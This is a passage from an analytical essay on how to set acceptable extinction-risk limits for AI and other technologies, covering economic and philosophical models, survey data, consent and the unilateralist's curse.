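Let u(c) be the well-being that a person gets from consuming c, with death scored as zero. Society should choose the *T* that makes e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. At that point, the gain from one more year of growth exactly balances the added danger, which happens when:

v(c) = g ÷ δ, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

Here u′(c) is the well-being from one extra dollar, so v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. v rises as people get richer, because a year of life brings them more well-being and an extra dollar adds less.

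Suppose that the AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction. Then *g* ÷ *δ* is 10, and society should run it until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With today's consumption set at 1, the equations give:

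| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when v = 10 | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% |

A small change in the danger matters just as much. If the annual chance of extinction is 2 per cent, *g* ÷ *δ* is 5, below today's 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says that both of his risk figures are "completely made up". He also assumes in this model that there is no growth without the AI. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for such growth and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

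In a second model, Jones compares a future with ordinary growth of 2 per cent with an AI future that society can reach only by taking one immediate gamble on extinction. The largest risk worth taking is:

δ* = 1 − (value of the ordinary future ÷ value of the AI future)

With γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent, for example, his equations give the two futures values of 325 and 341.7, so the cutoff is 4.9 per cent. He also considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately, and one that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

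| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds so little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling there. When γ is 2, a year of life scores 6 at today's consumption and can never score more than 7, however rich people become, but there is no such ceiling on the benefit of extra years of life.

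Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not improve health, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent, because future generations would live longer too.

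Economists have some grounds for choosing between these rows. When γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses values above 1. But his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

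### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most weight to longer life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI that far surpasses human abilities to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if:

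(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The cutoff depends on how many years of life better medicine would add and on how much later years count. If people gained only 20 years, a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the cutoff at 33 per cent. If each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, Bostrom's equations lower the cutoff from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

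Bostrom then allows society to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the annual death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Without discounting, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the danger shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk works out at 19 per cent. If the risk started at 50 per cent, society would wait 9.4 years and then accept a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

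Much of that impatience comes from the present death rate Bostrom assumes. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, he sets it at a constant 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. But he also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than his formula implies. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, though the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged. One of the published waiting times is also wrong. For a 95 per cent initial risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

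In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research goes fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. The best course in these models is usually to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out future generations.

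In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström does not accept that as an excuse. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which question to study first, and that the models leave out what living people want, which for many includes a future for humanity after their own deaths. He expects that if the average person were asked to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years, they would think the question mad.

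A gamble can raise average life expectancy and still be indefensible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The first calculation therefore gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and for a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of the plan, and the gamble may be worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

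Bostrom has an answer to Kent's point about the asteroid test. Kent said that natural deaths do not excuse causing extra ones, and a collider could not prevent natural deaths. If AI could end most deaths from disease and ageing, then not building it would also lead to deaths, and a limit based only on the deaths AI might cause would leave out the deaths from not building it.

### The Faust parameter

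Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, chose a limit without using a model. According to Häggström, Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person should name the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. He called this number the Faust parameter and set his own at 2 per cent, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from some of them. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

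Häggström does not say exactly what level of risk he would accept, but he puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He notes that even a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because such calculations come close to Pascal's mugging.

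He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for one AI model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next, and for every model from every rival company. When each of *n* releases has an independent chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 35 releases each carried a 2 per cent risk, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. To keep the total at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

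Real releases are not independent. If the danger depends on a single unknown, such as whether a widely used training method is safe, one harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, and the total risk stays below 51 per cent. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could rise. Either way, a limit means little unless we know whether it applies to a release, a company, a year or, as Aaronson intended his, the whole development of AI.

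### What 933 Australians said

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of the 933 Australians in SARA 2025, a University of Queensland survey, expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year. Noetel writes that experts' assessments make AI at least 4,000 times riskier, equivalent to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

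Neither his article nor UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) shows how the researchers arrived at 4,000. The multiple implies 600,000 deaths a year, roughly as many as if five full Dreamliners crashed every day. These must be expected deaths, spread over many years. The lowest forecast that Noetel cites is a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, that would average about 2 million expected deaths a year, or 14,000 times the toll from flying. To get 4,000, one has to assume that a catastrophe would kill about 28 per cent of humanity on average, a figure that the article does not give.

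Aviation-level safety would be a loose standard compared with Kent's. If AI caused an expected 150 deaths a year, all from the risk of extinction, the annual chance of extinction would be about 2×10⁻⁸, nearly 20 million times his limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

As reported, the aviation question included no trade-off, and people can easily ask for more safety when they give up nothing for it. In the discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which covers an earlier survey in the series, one of the researchers said they did not know whether more prominent trade-offs would have changed the answers. The 2025 survey did include some. Noetel reports that 80 per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

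These answers are better evidence of what people would accept, which is far less risk than Bostrom's models allow. His simple comparison allows a 33 per cent risk for a gain of 20 years. It also favours launching at once with a 5 per cent risk over the ten-year delay. People alive today would have 1,330 expected years if the launch went ahead at once and about 1,090 if they waited, because many would die before the launch. The respondents may have been thinking of their grandchildren, or may not have had a life of 1,400 years in mind. Even so, about half of them did not rule out a 1 per cent risk, which is 10 trillion times the risk that Kent's limit allows in a year.

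### Choosing the inputs

The limits in this debate run from 10⁻²² a year to 97 per cent. The arithmetic behind each is mostly sound, so more careful calculation would not bring them closer together. Setting γ at 1 rather than 2 raises the acceptable chance of extinction in Jones's first model from about 4 per cent to 33 per cent, and policymakers who see only the result might not realise that it depends on this choice.

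Evidence can narrow the range of some inputs. Demographers know the death rate, and economists can study how people trade money against danger. But evidence can't settle whether unborn people count, or whether extinction is worse than the same number of expected deaths spread across many accidents.

These choices matter less for RHIC than for AI. The RHIC panel's theoretical estimate of the chance of making a typical negative strangelet, about 2×10⁻³⁵, is below even Kent's strictest limit, so anyone who trusts the theory can go ahead whatever their values. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is above Aaronson's limit. It is also slightly above Jones's cutoff for fast growth when γ is 2, but well below the cutoff if AI also halves the death rate, so whoever chooses the inputs largely makes the decision about AI.

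Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before any particular experiment, through a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. A risk threshold is one such limit. It sets in advance the level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Like any other limit, it would contain value judgements, but people could argue about them before a laboratory had built a machine it wanted to switch on.

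## Whether those exposed can consent

Setting a risk threshold leaves open who has the right to set it for everyone else. In medicine, patients decide for themselves. Doctors once made many of the decisions, often assuming they knew best, but informed consent replaced that ethos during the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. It quotes the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Patients must understand what they are agreeing to, be competent to decide and be free to refuse. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes proposals to extend this principle to risks from technology.

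The principle of consent works well in small groups. Häggström imagines a family of three in a taxi when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Because he asks first, the passengers can refuse. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, Altman is risking.

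Unanimous agreement quickly becomes very unlikely as a group grows. If each person independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to a project, four people will almost certainly all agree. The chance that everyone agrees falls to 37 per cent for a thousand people and to about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, thinks the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects that affect whole groups. If everyone has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. If objectors can be overruled, they have lost the right to opt out, and Hansson would no longer call the result informed consent. A universal veto would stop even ordinary life. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that neighbours could forbid each other to drive or to heat their houses with coal.

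### Weaker kinds of consent

Geoengineering raises the same problem. Some scientists have considered cooling the planet by putting sulphate particles into the atmosphere, and nobody on Earth could opt out of the effects. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines two substitutes for asking everyone for consent.

Planners who rely on implied consent infer that people would accept a new risk if they already accept a similar one elsewhere. Wong objects that this assumes that risk has a single objective scale and that people's values stay the same from one part of life to another. It also lets experts deduce the public's consent without asking for it. The inference is especially weak for extinction, because someone who boards an aeroplane accepts a small chance of dying, but not the same chance that her children and everyone else will die with her.

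The other is hypothetical consent, which depends on what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty, and philosophers have never agreed on which rule is right. A person who guards against the worst outcome would refuse a 1 per cent chance of extinction for almost any benefit, while a person who goes by the average outcome might accept it. Wong adds an older objection, that people who would have agreed have still not agreed. If a decision is acceptable because the imagined conditions were fair, the fairness justifies it without any need for the imagined consent.

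### A right not to be put at risk

Some philosophers start from rights instead. People have a right not to be killed, so perhaps they also have a right not to be put at risk of being killed. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm could still violate someone's rights. If any probability can, nearly everything people do violates someone's rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

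Smith describes two cases in which restricting the right to cover only high risks does not solve the problem. In one, the limit is one in 500,000. A man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. Each revolver has six chambers, so the risk is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, yet the stranger could surely complain that the man had violated his rights.

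*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) describes a man who has a toxic chemical to get rid of. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a one in 1,000 risk. Dumping it in a river would expose a million people to a risk of one in a million each, with about a 63 per cent chance of harming at least one of them. A right against high risks would protect the neighbour but nobody on the river, so respecting it would mean choosing the river, even though that is far more likely to harm someone.

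McCarthy concludes that people have a right against every imposed risk, however small, but that others may sometimes override it. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he reasons that someone who will die without an absent neighbour's drug may take it, though she infringes the neighbour's property right and owes compensation. The greater the burden on the person whose right is infringed, the more good the act must do to be justified. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a one-unit harm that is certain. A drive in the country therefore needs little justification, while exposing someone to intense radiation may be impossible to justify.

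Smith replies that a right which gives way to a wish for toast is worth very little. McCarthy explains that low-risk Russian roulette is worse than driving because the roulette player intends to impose the risk. Smith rejects this too. He argues that someone might play only because a third party had offered him toast, and that this would still be an outrage even though the player had no wish to endanger anyone.

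On McCarthy's view, a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction infringes eight billion people's rights, and its builders owe each of them a justification. A very large benefit might provide one, but McCarthy allows that some burdens may be too great for any benefit to justify, and he does not say how great those burdens must be. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers a duty to compensate the victims of routine risky activities, but extinction would leave no victims to pay.

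### Before the gamble or afterwards

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires a justification to each person. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that under this theory an act is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. The theory does not let small complaints add up to outweigh a large one, so preventing headaches, however many, could not justify leaving someone to die. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks the theory is well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. But contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to the people it harms (*ex post*).

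Johann Frick's example, which Rüger discusses, involves a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine. Judged afterwards, their complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the first vaccine is right. Judged beforehand, the answer changes. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child:

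0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, compared with 8

Parents who cared only about their own child would choose the second vaccine, and so would Frick. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

Rüger finds the argument seductive and thinks that contractualists should resist it. He imagines a villain who puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them heavily reinforced. A bystander has to choose between one shot at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, and a shot at each of the others, which will disfigure 25 people and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist has to save her. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's prospects are:

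shoot the weak box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62

shoot the others: (25 × 9.5 + 10) ÷ 26 = 9.52

Judged beforehand, killing the person in the weak box is now better for everybody. Rüger cannot see how painting the boxes could make the killing right. On Bostrom's figures, a lottery that killed 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would slightly raise everyone's life expectancy beforehand, so the same reasoning would allow it. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

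Extinction differs from all these cases because the risks to different people are not independent. In the vaccine case, some children almost certainly die so that others can keep the use of both legs. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, so no survivors benefit from other people's deaths. That removes Rüger's main objection to judging beforehand. It also means that those who judge by outcomes have to forbid any project with the slightest chance of causing extinction if they count the victims' complaint at full strength. They could instead reduce the complaint to 1 per cent of its strength because it will probably never arise, but then they would be judging beforehand too.

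### What a 1 per cent risk means to different people

Suppose, then, that a technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at once and will otherwise lengthen everyone's life. Let *L* be the number of years a person can expect without it and *G* the number she gains if it works. It raises her life expectancy if:

0.99 × (L + G) > L, or G > L ÷ 99

Suppose also that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. The 20-year-old in the table below has the death rate that Bostrom uses for healthy people of that age, about 0.07 per cent a year. The other figures are illustrative.

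| Person | Years left without it | Gain needed to offset a 1% risk | Chance of living to benefit if launched now | Chance if launched in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 60 | 7 months | 99% | 99.2% |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 1 month | 99% | 40% |
| Patient with a year to live | 1 | 4 days | 99% | almost none |

If the technology adds 20 years to every life, the young person, the 80-year-old and the patient all gain from an immediate launch. But they disagree about waiting, because a delay slightly improves the young person's chances, more than halves the 80-year-old's and leaves the patient with none.

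Circumstances matter as well as age. If success would give the 20-year-old 20 extra years, she could accept a risk of up to 25 per cent without being worse off. If she is poor and success would also make each year of her life twice as good, the limit rises to 62.5 per cent. Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the poor to have a selfish interest in launching earlier than comfortable people would want. He adds that this strengthens the case for speed if society gives priority to the worst off.

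Few people care only about their own lifespan or judge a gamble only by its average outcome. An old woman may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man may want to hurry for his parents', though Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. He also accepts that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the average number of years is the same. By the formula above, the half of Noetel's Australian respondents who refused a 1 per cent risk, even with 20 more years of life on offer, should all have accepted it.

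The 1 per cent risk is "acceptable to each person" if that means that it improves each person's life expectancy, but not if it means that each person would agree to it. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but under medical ethics a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent", and calls it paternalism to replace people's own preferences with a calculation of what is good for them. Doctors have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but someone could ask people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence.

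### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson looks for a rule that protects individuals without giving each of them a veto. He starts with the example of a gas leak in a factory. One repairman can stop it, with a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, so anyone who only wants to minimise expected deaths has to send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man.

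He then assumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, and asks when something else may override that right. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

| A person may be exposed to a risk only if ... | Hansson's objection |
|---|---|
| its benefits to anyone outweigh it | One person can suffer for another's gain |
| its benefits to her outweigh it | She could stop strangers from driving in her city |
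| it benefits her, or she gains from a system in which people share the same risk | Drivers can accept each other's risks, but the neighbours of two factories cannot trade different ones |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and barely gain |
| it belongs to an equitable system of that kind | None; this is his proposal |

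Under the last rule, the people imposing a risk have to show why it is permissible to expose each person to it, not just that the risk is worth taking overall.

A project that risks extinction could meet part of this standard, since everyone would face the same danger and a technology that cured most diseases would be to nearly everyone's advantage. It is much more doubtful that people would be exchanging risks or benefits with the builders. Drivers endanger one another, and people who live near one factory use what another produces, but hardly anyone can expose the builders of a superintelligent AI to a comparable danger in return. Most people's benefit would depend on how the builders share the gains.

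Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. One large gap is that it does not settle who judges whether the system is fair. A dictator could fully satisfy the rule by imposing a risk on everyone and distributing the benefits equally, but people who care about legitimacy would still ask who authorized him to do so.

### Why a national vote is not enough

Groups usually vote to authorise what their members will never agree on unanimously. To decide who should vote, many democrats appeal to the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Wong finds that this principle underlies the Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposals for governing geoengineering. Under these proposals, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, get their prior informed consent.

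The principle is awkward in ordinary politics because one country's taxes or farm subsidies affect people far away, and often nobody can tell in advance whom a decision will affect. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that taking the principle seriously would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything. Such a broad say is hard to accept for a farm subsidy but much easier to accept for a risk of extinction, which threatens everyone alive.

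A national vote falls far short of this. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even if every American voted to accept the risk, 96 per cent of the people exposed would have had no vote. Voters who lose an election have reasons to accept the result: they took part, they can hold the winners to account and they may win next time. A Brazilian has none of these reasons to accept an American result. She also cannot count on American voters to look after her because, as a commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper observes, voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries.

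A country has a better claim to refuse an existential risk than to accept one. If Americans voted to stop their own companies from taking such a risk, they might deprive Brazilians of a benefit, but they would not endanger Brazilian lives in the way they would by voting to let the companies proceed.

Häggström wants consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He also wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be a far better mandate than any government or company has now, but it could still leave billions of people exposed against their will. Losing a vote is easier to accept when the decision can later be reversed, and nobody could reverse extinction. Requiring a majority of two-thirds or nine-tenths would protect more objectors, but it would also let a smaller group block the project, which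 is some of the trouble with vetoes.

Some writers on geoengineering have given up on direct consent. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer under which a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong thinks the choice between such schemes depends on one's ideal of democracy. People who want citizens to deliberate and decide for themselves will favour explicit consent, while supporters of representative government may accept decisions by elected institutions. Representative government is the more practical ideal for extinction risks, but it needs institutions that represent the whole world. States could agree to a treaty, but many governments do not answer to their own citizens, and methods such as citizens' assemblies could only partly make up for that.

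### People who do not exist yet

People who are not yet born cannot vote. Wong points out that geoengineering could affect people for generations, so it would be impossible to get everyone's explicit consent. But a trustee could at least speak for future people who are going to exist, for example by arguing for a tolerable climate, which those born in 2100 will presumably want.

Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs them. Contractualists judge an act by the complaints individuals could have against it, and someone who never exists cannot have one. On that view, extinction would wrong only the people it killed. Other philosophers think the loss of all future lives would be a disaster even if it wronged no one, because good lives are valuable whoever lives them. Kent's stricter limit, which counted future lives, depends on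 such a view.

This disagreement affects how much consent could justify. Suppose everyone alive agreed to take a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Their agreement might be enough if extinction wrongs only the living, but it might not be if the future has value of its own, because they would be gambling with something that does not belong only to them. No such agreement exists, however, and the builders of a dangerous technology must justify the risk to the living whichever view is correct.

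### The risk of not acting

Refusing a technology also harms people who haven't consented. In reply to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A strict rule of consent can't resolve this conflict. If each person could veto whatever put her at risk, a 20-year-old could veto the launch of superintelligence and a dying patient could veto the delay, so no option would be permitted. Hansson expects the same stalemate wherever every option carries some risk.

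Defenders of rights can reply that imposing a risk is different from failing to remove one. The right Hansson starts from protects people against risks created by other people's actions, and a company that declines to build an AI does not cause the heart disease that the AI might have cured. A dying man may agree to a dangerous operation on himself, but he may not have the surgeon perform it on everyone else in the hospital, even if his life depends on it. Nobody can launch a superintelligence for volunteers only, so a patient's consent to its risks does not cover the other people who would be exposed to them.

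This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the sick have a right to an immediate launch, but it works less well as a defence of a ban. A government that forbids a technology is also acting, and it may use force against people who want to develop a cure. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do harm, such as driving the work underground or into military programmes, or requiring so much surveillance and control that the world becomes more totalitarian. The people who would suffer from these effects can also demand a justification.

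At the rate of 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom gives, 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay cut the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would prevent 360 million expected deaths among today's eight billion people. Waiting would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented if AI could stop nearly all deaths as soon as it was launched. No medicine could reach everyone that fast, and this comparison gives no extra weight to the survival of humanity. Still, voters ought to see both numbers. Most Australians surveyed backed this delay, but the question, as Noetel reported it, did not mention the people who would die waiting.

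## How a small group of insiders goes wrong, and when it does not

Consent aside, a small group may judge a risk badly even if its members are clever, honest and trying to help.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and all of them want what is best for the world. If publication would do more harm than good, most will probably see this and not publish, but the discovery becomes public if even one of them misjudges. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, so harmful acts happen too often.

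In their model, each actor's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error. Let the true value be −1, so that the act is harmful, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. The chance of a smaller error is 0.841, so the chance that someone goes ahead is:

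one actor: 1 − 0.841 = 16%

five actors: 1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%

With twenty actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the harmful act is 97 per cent. None of them is selfish, and none leans towards action, since their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. A group rarely makes the opposite mistake of forgoing a beneficial act. If the true value were +1, a group of five would fail to act only if all five were too pessimistic, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

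One scientist's change of mind can be enough to set off a dangerous project. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses, which might make an enormous explosion possible. He vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others who had noticed did the same. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which by this account set off the British bomb project.

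The 58 per cent figure applies when the five actors make independent errors. Real experts read the same papers and train in the same places, so they often make the same errors. The table shows how the model's results change as the correlation between the actors' errors rises, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one of five proceeds | Chance that most of the five want to proceed |
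|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

The curse is weaker when actors think alike, because five such actors behave much like one. But voting also helps less in that case. A majority of five independent actors would approve the harmful act only 3 per cent of the time, while a majority of five identical actors would approve it as often as one actor alone.

### Three ways to lift the curse

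The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This may fail if the actors do not know of each other, if they still disagree afterwards, or if the information is itself dangerous.

Another remedy is for each actor to allow for the curse privately, as experienced bidders do at auctions. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so experienced bidders offer less than they think it is worth. In a version of the model where acts are as likely to be good as bad, two actors should each proceed only if their estimate of the act's value is above 0.54, and four actors only if it is above 1.

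*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an online essay, illustrates this remedy with a scientific paper that might be dangerous. A scientist's choice to publish matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others have presumably all seen a danger, so she should doubt her own judgement that the paper is safe. But if everyone reasons this way, their silence is not evidence of what they think about the paper. The solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time.

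Suppose 15 scientists could each publish a paper, and each has a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether it is harmful. If they all follow their own judgement, at least one of them will publish a harmful paper 99 per cent of the time. Under the essay's formula, each scientist who favours publication should publish with a probability of only about 15 per cent. That cuts the chance of a harmful paper being published to about 43 per cent, but creates an 18 per cent chance that nobody publishes a good one. A majority vote reduces the chance of either mistake to less than 2 per cent.

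The third remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to carry out the act, partly because these people are easy to identify. They admit that such a vote may leave out most of the people the act would affect.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of twenty countries can veto a good project, the most pessimistic one decides for all. But when a project could end humanity, wrongly blocking it is usually easier to correct than wrongly going ahead.

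The curse does not explain every bad decision, because it requires several actors who can each go ahead alone. Only one laboratory had RHIC, for example. The curse fits AI better, since several companies and countries are trying to build superhuman systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious of them may determine the outcome. But a race adds a danger that the model does not include. Officials who correctly estimate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI might accept it because they think falling behind a rival would be worse. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI developers are partly driven by the thought "If we don't do it, somebody else will". Better risk estimates would not help people who reason this way, because they would need some assurance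 that their rivals will stop too.

### Who joins and who stays away

People who think a project is too dangerous tend to refuse to work on it or leave, so its staff are not a random sample of the people who could have joined.

Suppose, in the same model, that 1,000 engineers consider joining a project whose true value is −1, and that each joins if her own estimate is above zero. About 159 will join. Their estimates average about +0.5, so they sincerely believe that they are doing good. A poll of the staff would find no opposition, because the 841 or so engineers who correctly judged the project harmful work elsewhere.

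The vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggest has a weakness. It favours enthusiasts by leaving out people who lack the ability to carry out the project, some of whom never acquired the skills because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. The Manhattan Project lost a doubter when Rotblat left, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

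If AI companies selected people in this way, we would expect researchers outside them to be more worried than those inside. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the two groups are about equally worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more. He also notes that the companies' heads gave the same warnings before they had companies.

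Alexander's evidence counters the suspicion that the warnings are a marketing trick, but it does not rule out self-selection, because people who agree on how large a risk is can still disagree about whether to accept it. Two researchers may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. One refuses to work on the technology, and the other joins a company because she thinks the benefits justify the risk or that she will be more careful than whoever would take her place. A survey of probability estimates alone would show no difference between them. Critics select themselves too, since people who think a danger is negligible seldom spend their careers studying it.

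### Shared values

Insiders may also agree with each other about what matters, and disagree with almost everyone else. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make this charge against the academic study of existential risk. They describe its most influential outlook as a "techno-utopian approach" built on three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, beings with longer and richer lives than humans can have.
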